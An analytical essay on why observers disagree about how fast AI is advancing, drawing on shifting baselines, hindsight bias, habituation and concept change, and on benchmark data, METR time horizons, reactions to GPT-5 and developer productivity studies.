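# Shifting baselines and normalization in judgments of how fast AI is advancing

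## What it means to judge the pace of AI progress, and how the judgment can go wrong

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast it is advancing, and some of the disagreement may be due to memory. To call the pace fast or slow, an observer has to recall what AI could do at some earlier date, assess what it can do now, and compare the change with what they had expected, and they can make a mistake at any of these steps.

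Judging the pace of AI progress means comparing current systems with an earlier state, the observer's baseline. As people get used to each new system, their baseline may move forward, making the total change look smaller than it was. The idea comes from ecology, and *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) traces it to a 1995 paper on fisheries by Daniel Pauly. Without knowing how people measure AI, it is hard to settle whether something similar happens with it.

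### Benchmarks, saturation and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, so that researchers can compare systems on the same work. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether an AI can fix real problems in open-source software. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) reported that the best score on it rose from 4.4% to about 72% in roughly a year.

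A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer registers improvement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, had this problem when comparing GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, three generations of OpenAI's language models. Most tests on which GPT-3 had scored above a trivial level were no longer useful by the time GPT-5 appeared. Other OpenAI models had already reached 93% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Even when a benchmark is not saturated, a percentage point does not always represent the same amount of progress. Going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* illustrates this with a school test, where a pupil who gets six answers out of ten is not 50% better at maths than one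 who gets four.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, devised a measure that expresses AI ability as a length of time instead of a percentage score. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs the AI on the same tasks, fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works unattended for two hours, or that it can do whatever a person does in two hours. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, unlike the work in most jobs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the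 paper that introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

Time-horizon measurements saturate too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026 it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update's new task set includes far longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue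 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continues on tasks where a machine can check the answer, but models do worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

People who agree on the measurements can still disagree about the pace of progress if they expected different things. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed the year so far in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. That was fast by historical standards. But Greenblatt had seen good arguments that 2025 might bring a very rapid jump, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by August, and progress was slow compared with that.

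### Which change, and a change in what

They can also disagree because some are judging cumulative progress, the total change in what AI can do since a stated date, while others are judging only the latest step. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had 36 times the time horizon of GPT-3, and that GPT-5 had 25 times that of GPT-4, a 900-fold gain over two generations. But METR put GPT-5's time horizon at about 137 minutes, and o3, released only months earlier, was already at about 110. GPT-5 was therefore a gain of about a quarter for someone who had been using o3, and a 25-fold gain for someone who had last looked at AI in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out.

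Both comparisons are legitimate, but it is easy to mistakenly substitute one for the other. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), thought it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had moved people towards their own cautious position, since a single product update is weak evidence of a field's trajectory.

Their caution rests on a different distinction, between capability, meaning what a system can do when tested, and impact, meaning what its use changes in work and society. Narayanan and Kapoor place a "long causal chain" between the two, in which developers have to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws often have to change before much else changes. They cite Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years to 2026, which was strikingly accurate about the technology and mostly wrong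 about the social effects. So a person who says that AI has hardly altered their working life and a person who says that AI has improved enormously may both be right.

Benchmark scores measure only part of a model's capability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The result shows how the models do on messier work than benchmarks contain, but not how much they have changed the work of people who use them.

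### Four errors

Suppose an observer tried GPT-4 in spring 2023 and wrote down that it managed about half of the coding jobs that take a professional five minutes, that she expected AI to reach one-hour jobs by summer 2025, and that she would call a program intelligent if it could finish a two-hour job. GPT-5, released in August 2025, managed about half of the jobs that take a little over two hours. She will conclude that AI advanced faster than she expected and met her criterion if she consults her notes, but she can go wrong in several ways if she relies on memory.

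A shifting baseline occurs when a more recent reference point replaces an older one, making the total change look smaller than it was. She recalls GPT-4 handling half-hour jobs, so she thinks the field has improved by a factor of four or five instead of 25. This can happen even if she remembers her forecast perfectly.

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to overstate how likely they had thought it was. Someone may remember accurately how weak GPT-4 was but misremember her own forecast, believing she had predicted all along that AI would be able to do two-hour jobs. The advance then seems to her to have arrived on schedule.

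Habituation is a weakening response to something that is repeated or stays present. The review *Habituation to pain* quotes the standard definition, "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation", which excludes declines caused by tired senses or muscles. In this case, she can recite both the old state and the old forecast, but the latest doubling does not move her, though one of the same size astonished her in 2023.

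Concept change is a shift in what counts as an instance of a category. Someone whose memory and capacity for surprise are intact may still come to reserve the word "intelligent" for a program that chooses its own projects. The Scientific American article *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes this as a general habit. It begins with Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine passes his test if a judge, conversing by text, cannot tell it from a person.

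Each of these errors can occur alone, and they don't always make progress look small. Soga and Gaston discuss a "memory illusion" in which older people remember the past as more different from the present than it was. Similarly, an observer who remembers the chatbots of 2023 as worse than they were would overrate the progress since then.

There are other ways to underrate AI besides these four. In June 2024 Garrison Lovely, the journalist who reported the SWE-bench scores, wrote that there had been only "marginal improvements" since GPT-4. In January 2025, in *Is AI hitting a wall or moving faster than ever*, he said he now thought he had been wrong, because AI was advancing quickly in technical fields that everyday users do not see. He had stated his baseline, GPT-4, and it was the right one, but by his own account he had overlooked what current systems could do.

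### Looking back and forecasting

Underrating past progress and predicting too little future progress are different errors, and much of the argument about AI depends on distinguishing them. With time horizons, for example, the gain so far is the present horizon divided by the baseline. A simple forecast doubles the present horizon once for each doubling period still to come, but does not use the baseline.

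Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, knew how fast AI had been advancing but underestimated how much the pace would increase. On 14 January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that the trend had steepened and forecast 24 hours, with 15 and 40 as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks METR estimated the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. The estimate was rough, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but on 5 March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

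A forecast that was too low does not by itself show that a baseline shifted. But a shifted baseline can cause a low forecast if the forecaster infers the rate of change from memory. A 25-fold gain between March 2023 and August 2025 is a doubling about every six months. An observer who misremembers GPT-4 as a half-hour system will calculate a doubling about every 13 months, and if she extrapolates from that, she will forecast far too little progress. If she had taken the rate from METR's chart, her bad memory would not have affected her forecast.

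### What would count as evidence

Showing that a baseline has shifted requires records of what earlier systems could do and of what people later recall about them. Ideally, researchers would ask the same people at several dates. Soga and Gaston's review covers 73 studies of environmental change, all of which compared people of different ages or lengths of experience at a single time. Such comparisons cannot distinguish a norm that has shifted from a lasting difference between generations, and most of the studies also lacked the historical measurements needed to rule out the memory illusion. Records of earlier capabilities are better for AI, since METR's series covers models back to 2019, but dated recollections from the same observers are harder to find.

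The essential record for detecting hindsight bias is an expectation written down before the outcome. Psychologists use two designs, which Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) combined in one experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*. In the memory design, people estimate a probability, learn what happened, and then try to recall their estimate. In the hypothetical design, people who know the outcome say what they would have estimated without it, and researchers compare their answers with those of people who do not know it. Results can depend on which question researchers ask. In an experiment reported in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' recollections of their expectations shifted towards the outcome, while their ratings of how foreseeable and inevitable it had been went down.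 A person who says that nobody could have seen a new AI model coming may therefore still misremember their own forecast.

Habituation is the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires evidence that people reacted less strongly to changes of the same size, and there is no agreed unit of size. Even time horizons do not provide one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks which take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks which take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Someone who was equally impressed by both jumps would have underreacted to the second, and a chart of horizons would not show this.

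Researchers can detect concept change by asking the same people to classify the same items at different times. In Levari, Gilbert and colleagues' *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), participants judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from purple to blue, was blue. When the experimenters made blue dots rarer, participants began to call some dots blue that they had earlier rejected. When blue dots instead became more common, participants grew less willing to call a given dot blue, which is the closer parallel to a field where impressive results keep multiplying. Testing this for AI would mean showing people the same machine output years apart and asking both times whether it was impressive. A different answer would show that their criterion had changed, but not whether the change was justified.

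One view is that observers underrate how far AI has come because, as Lovely argued in TIME, progress has become invisible to most people. Another is that observers judge the pace fairly or overrate it. Naam (2026) contends in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from benchmarks far exceed what AI does on real work inside OpenAI and Google. A third view is that changing standards are mostly learning, because some of what looks like moving the goalposts is what *Summits and Goalposts* calls a legitimate "false summit", a capability that seemed sufficient for intelligence until a machine had it.

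## The case that observers underrate how far AI has come

Garrison Lovely and Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, both think that people who judge AI by chatbots and headlines greatly underestimate how far it has come. Lovely's main reason is that the gains are in technical fields that ordinary users never test. Lambert's is that companies release models so often that each one looks like a small improvement. Epoch AI supplies most of the measurements behind the argument. Many journalists concluded the opposite when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

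### Gains that most people never test

Lovely wrote his January 2025 TIME essay in response to a run of articles about a slowdown in AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested that making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains, and reports described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Lovely's first example of progress that most people could not see was AI's improvement on a set of PhD-level science questions designed so that a web search does not help much. People who use a chatbot to draft emails would not have noticed this improvement. In June 2023 the best model did barely better than chance on the hardest of the questions. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 outscored human experts, and in December o3 did better still.

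Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, adds in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that simple questions often have a correct answer, so once a model usually gives it, little can improve except speed and cost. A person's everyday questions are then like a saturated benchmark, on which better models can no longer score much higher.

How much progress people notice also depends on which model they use. Mowshowitz reports Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, as saying that progress is steady at any given price and speed but looks faster to people who use the slower, more expensive models that reason at length before answering. GPT-5 came in several versions, and in *GPT-5s Are Alive* Mowshowitz judged the fast one not much better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, apart from its personality, but the reasoning one a substantial upgrade over o3. Someone who tried only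 the fast version could have judged it accurately and still underestimated how far AI had advanced.

All this explains how people could miss progress, but Lovely had weaker evidence that the hidden progress was already having large effects. In the companion post, *Is AI hitting a wall or moving faster than ever*, he cited a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers reporting that materials scientists with AI tools discovered 44% more materials. MIT later said the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse, and TIME removed its reference to it. Lovely also acknowledged that the hidden gains of 2024 might add up to a smaller leap than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

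### The reception of GPT-5

New Scientist's headline was "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". The New Yorker asked "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" and the Financial Times asked "Is AI hitting a wall?" Joe Wilkins's Futurism article, *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, said that GPT-5 had landed with "a wet thud". In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), the computer scientist David Bader said that improvements were slowing and were less dramatic than those of the first few releases.

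Some of the disappointment was about the launch, when OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning and the software meant to send each question to the right version of GPT-5 did not work properly. But the New Scientist article also claimed that on many benchmarks GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Lovely asked the reporter, Alex Wilkins, which benchmarks he meant, and reports in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* that Wilkins named two. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 scored a few points higher. On HumanEval, GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 scored 67%, and GPT-5 scored 93.4%.

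Lovely objects that these tests were nearly saturated. The successor to a model that scored 86% can gain at most 14 points, a third of what GPT-4 gained on MMLU. On HumanEval, GPT-4 cut the failure rate about threefold, from 100% to 33%, and GPT-5 cut it fivefold, to 6.6%, so GPT-5 made the larger improvement if one counts failures instead of successes. The difference between the two models was clear on tests with more room for improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4 Turbo, a later and better version of GPT-4, solved 2.8% of the problems, and GPT-5 solved 65%.

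Epoch AI made the comparison more systematically. It measured the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on benchmarks prominent in that period, and the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on benchmarks prominent later. It calls this a "naive approach" and the choice of tests a "difficult and subjective exercise". To capture "perceived progress", it chose widely cited tests, especially those on which the earlier model had struggled. It lacked results for the original GPT-4 on three tests and used later versions of the model instead, so it probably understates the gain to GPT-5.

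The choice of tests is the more serious problem. If a test is on the list partly because the old model did badly on it, the new model is likely to show a big gain, so we cannot tell from large gains in both periods which generation improved more. Time horizons avoid this problem because METR places all three models on one scale, where the gain was 36-fold to GPT-4 and 25-fold to GPT-5.

Lovely concedes that a smaller factor suggests a relative slowdown, but notes that the second interval was shorter. The shorter interval fully accounts for the difference. The horizon doubled every 6.6 months over the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and every 6.2 months over the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

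METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, lowered GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is now about 61-fold. Even if the modelling correction METR made in March 2026 took the full 20% off GPT-5's horizon and nothing off GPT-4's, the gain would be about 49-fold. The estimates are very uncertain, and the range for GPT-5 alone is 117 to 480 minutes. METR did not re-estimate GPT-3's horizon, so there is no revised figure for the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

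Lovely and Mowshowitz worried that the story that GPT-5 had failed was misleading officials in Washington. Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", and the Financial Times linked a change in American policy on chip exports to falling expectations. Mowshowitz doubted the link because the administration had chosen that policy months earlier. He thought GPT-5 had only given the administration a new talking point.

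### Many small releases

"Lots of small steps make for big change," Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, explaining why progress had felt slow. Epoch's data on how long each model stays in the lead can be used to work through his argument.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number for general capability. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. None led for longer than o1's 98 days.

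If the best score rises at a constant rate, the gain each time a new model takes the lead is that rate multiplied by the time since the last change, so shorter leads mean smaller gains even if progress has not slowed. The rate has in fact gone up. Epoch AI estimates that the best models without step-by-step reasoning gained about 6 points a year, and that the best reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024, have gained 14. At 6 points a year, a lead as long as GPT-4's would end with a gain of 5.8 points. At 14 points a year, a seven-week lead would end with a gain of 1.9. Someone comparing each new leader with the last would see a gain a third as large, even though progress was more than twice as fast.

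People will draw the wrong conclusion from this if they compare each new model with the best one available the day before. Lovely thinks that they do this by default. Someone who did so between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have seen ten changes of leader:

| New leader | Released | Index score | Gain over previous leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
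| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |

GPT-5's gain of 2.5 points was almost exactly the average for the ten, and its score was within a tenth of a point of Epoch's trend line for that date. The total gain since GPT-4 was 23.8 points, compared with about 13 for the upgrade from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 that astonished early ChatGPT users. The 13-point figure uses OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which scored about 113.

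The table also shows a limit to the argument. More than half of the 23.8 points came from two large steps, o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 in December. The articles about a slowdown that Lovely was answering in TIME appeared at that time. Small steps cannot explain why people overlooked the two biggest gains of the period, but Lovely's other argument can, because these models improved most at mathematics, science and programming.

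GPT-4 may also have been a misleading standard for judging later releases. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that Epoch's finding could mean either that competition has become fiercer or that GPT-4 was an outlier. Lovely argues for the second. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, its underlying technology was nearly a year old, so the public saw several years of development arrive within a few months. After that, companies began to release models almost as soon as they had trained them. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, disappointment with GPT-5 was inevitable because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had all been so consequential. The name mattered too. Lovely thinks OpenAI could have called o3 "GPT-5" when it announced the model in December 2024, and that o3 would probably have seemed to deserve the name more than the model that eventually got it.

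Epoch's ranking also has weaknesses. It counts any increase as a change of leader, so Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points even though each score was uncertain by several points either way. If Epoch counted only clear improvements, several leads would be somewhat longer. The scores also shift when Epoch refits the index, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a change of statistical method in November 2026, after Epoch had published these figures. But the index is not the only evidence of acceleration. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures of capability showed strong evidence of it.

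### The record on Humanity's Last Exam

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam show that AI can improve a great deal while each new model attracts little notice. The exam is a set of very difficult questions written by experts in more than 100 fields. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) reported that the best model answered 8% of the full set correctly. GPT-5 set a new record on the exam that August, according to *AISN 61 OpenAI releases GPT-5*. By autumn the best systems scored about 25%, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl). In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

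The first and last figures are not strictly comparable, because the models of early 2025 answered without tools. Some of the rise reflects what later models could look up or compute. The best system's share of correct answers rose about ninefold, but this does not mean AI became nine times better, since the share of wrong answers fell by a factor of three and a half, from 92% to about 26%. Even on a cautious reading, this is a large change in less than two years, and few people ask chatbots questions of this kind. The exam may soon be saturated as well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) already describes evaluations as falling behind the progress they are meant to measure.

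Bengio and his co-authors lead the International AI Safety Report, a yearly assessment backed by 30 countries. Explaining why they had to update it early, they wrote that abilities that would have seemed startling a year before had become "footnotes in product updates", and that this normalization made it hard to keep calibrated views of how fast AI was improving. This comes close to saying that baselines shift, but it is the testimony of people who follow the field closely, and they offer no measurements of anyone's views.

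### GPT-5 as a small step over o3

Critics of GPT-5 can reply that they were judging only the latest step and judged it correctly, and most people who defend the pace of progress agree with them about that step. Mowshowitz wrote that the jump from GPT-4o and o3 to GPT-5 was nothing like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, called it incremental, and disappointing only to people with unrealistic expectations. METR's later figures make the step look somewhat bigger, with o3 at 121 minutes and GPT-5 at 214, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. On Epoch's index, the step was 2.9 points.

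So the reply succeeds for anyone who was deciding whether to switch from o3 or who had expected something spectacular. Greenblatt had thought very fast progress in 2025 plausible, and he was right to count GPT-5 as evidence against it. Lambert argued that small steps add up, but he still thought the release seriously weakened arguments for an exponential takeoff. He also expected benchmark scores to rise a bit more slowly from then on, but Epoch's index rose 12.5 points in the ten months after GPT-5, slightly faster than the earlier trend.

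The reply does not justify the claim that progress was slowing, because a rate of progress has to measure the gain and the time over the same period. Gary Marcus, in *GPT-5 hot take*, granted "Good progress on many fronts" but complained that GPT-5 was only "part of the pack", and cited "almost 3 years" and billions of dollars. The AI commentator Peter Gostev, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was irritated by people who said they had waited two years for an iterative update. They were measuring the gain since o3 but the time since GPT-4.

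Epoch's index rose 2.9 points between o3 and GPT-5 in just under four months, or about 9.5 points a year. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 it rose 23.8 points in 29 months, or about 9.9 points a year. Someone who divides GPT-5's gain over o3 by the time since GPT-4 gets 1.2 points a year, about an eighth of the true rate.

It also doesn't help Alex Wilkins's comparison in New Scientist, which was explicitly between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The argument from Cal Newport, the computer scientist who wrote the New Yorker article, is more robust. In a post about the article, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, he says that after GPT-4 companies got diminishing returns from making models bigger. They turned to refining models after the main training, which in his view brought much more focused improvements. His claim is about how broad the gains are, so a person could accept every figure in Epoch's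 comparison and still agree with him.

It is harder to say whether the critics' baselines had shifted. Gostev thought so, telling them that they were "forgetting how crap GPT-4 actually was". He went back to the June 2023 version and struggled to find any interesting task that it could do. This is good evidence that GPT-4 was weak, but it does not show that the critics remembered it as stronger. They may have remembered it accurately but not thought to compare GPT-5 with it. In that case they made an error of inference, and reminding them of the right comparison should be enough to correct it. The August 2025 coverage does not record what the critics thought GPT-4 had been able to do, so we cannot tell from it which explanation is right.

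## The case that observers judge the pace fairly or overrate it

Someone can accept every benchmark gain since GPT-4 and still think that most talk about AI is exaggerated. People who hold this view say that the public judges AI by its most striking results and hears about it mostly from companies and researchers who benefit when progress sounds fast. They also say that people assume whatever AI can do in a test is already changing how everyone works. Their best evidence comes from software, where researchers have compared developers' beliefs about AI with its actual effect on their work.

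### Judging AI by its best results

Companies publish their best results, journalists write about surprising ones, and users share outputs that astonish them. Failures are common and dull, so few people pass them on. Suppose a model completes a certain job one time in 20. A video of the success is genuine, but an employer who gives the model 20 such jobs should expect 19 failures.

In *Beyond the AI Hype*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that companies can also tune models for particular benchmarks or report only their best scores. It still defends judging AI by what AI does best. It argues that people can choose to use AI only for those tasks, as biologists do when they predict the shapes of proteins, so it matters little that a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry". This defence is good when users can pick the task and check the answer, but weaker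 for a whole job, which usually includes parts that AI does badly.

An observer who judges AI systems by their best demonstrations can still judge the pace of progress fairly. If she compares the best demonstration of 2023 with the best of 2026, she may overrate both systems and still get the change between them about right. She will overrate the pace if she compares today's best demonstration with the ordinary answers she remembers getting from early ChatGPT.

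### Who benefits when progress sounds fast

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreements over whether AI will transform society are mostly about how technology and history work, and that technical expertise does not settle them. It adds that people who think transformative AI is coming have a reason to get there first, so their belief encourages the race they predict. It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who has money in AI himself, accusing some company heads of warning about AI because regulation would protect them from new competitors.

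A claim can be true even if the person making it has a motive to exaggerate, and outsiders can examine some of these claims. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Using standard economic models and assuming that each line of code was as good as before, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with him. Even on Kwa's assumptions, eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job.

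### How much developers thought AI helped them

METR had already tested such beliefs in a randomised trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers randomly decided for each job whether the developer could use AI. When developers could use it, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

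Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The jobs actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts were even further off; economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers chose the tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, which matters because AI can inflate counts of code or finished tasks without anyone getting more done. But the trial was small, and the developers knew their own code unusually well. Only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They caution that AI may well help in other settings, and that later models might help in this one.

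METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it reported that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Some people refused to take part for the same reason. METR therefore treats the results as very weak evidence of how much AI's help had grown.

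METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Workers gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording, and METR suspects that even these are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people gave answers of ten times or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

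People who overrate how much AI helps them may still be right about how quickly that help is growing. If they exaggerate by a similar proportion each year, the exaggeration cancels out when they compare years. The survey's respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and put the figure at 2 times a year later, an increase by a factor of about 1.5. In METR's first trial, developers using AI worked at 84% of their unaided speed. In the second, the returning developers worked at 122% of it, an increase by a factor of about 1.45. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the survey and the trials covered different people and METR distrusts the second trial's figures.

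### More code, and somewhat more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, using Microsoft's records to see when they adopted AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. They counted output at several stages, from lines of code to releases (finished versions that a project makes available). The table shows output after a developer had adopted all three generations of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

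| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work between writing code and releasing software, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human work at the next, so more of one can replace very little of the other.

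In a simplified version of their model where the two inputs count equally, output is proportional to (A⁻³ + H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A is what AI supplies and H is human work. If human work stays fixed, output rises by about 24% when A increases to 2.8 times its starting level, and by only 26% when A increases to a million times that level.

The gains shrank again when software reached the public. On four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, the number of new apps generally grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need longer to find them.

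The study was not an experiment, so developers may have adopted AI just as they were becoming busier for other reasons. To guard against this, the researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same analysis on coding tools that do not use AI. The data also leave out software that companies write for internal use, where much of the benefit might be. Even so, anyone who judges AI's impact by the amount of code it produces will greatly overrate it.

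### Predictions that ran ahead of events

People have long overestimated future progress in AI. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Fisher and Severini describe an earlier example, the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling and derived from it a general law of accelerating progress. He later extended the law to thought, which he had no measurements of, and predicted that by 2025 at the latest progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

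People remember such predictions because they failed, and few retell the ones that were too cautious. A fairer test would use forecasts collected before the outcome was known, such as those in a 2016 survey of AI researchers.

Driverless cars are a more recent case. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla did not start its first small robotaxi service, in Austin, until June 2025. By July 2026 the service had reached only a handful of other cities, in Texas and Florida, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026).

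Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is well ahead. It offers rides in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October, but Waymo still drove seven times as many nationwide, as Fred Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to the regulator's data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That was 50% more than a year earlier.

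Waymo's service still has clear limits. From July to September its cars drove nearly half their California miles without a passenger, and its remote staff helped a car about four times for every 100 rides. The company also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Musk's prediction was wrong by years, but anyone who concluded from failed predictions like his that driverless cars do not work is now underrating them.

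### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. It included numerical predictions that the group could check later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the group found that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a change that the scenario placed a year away would take about 18 months.

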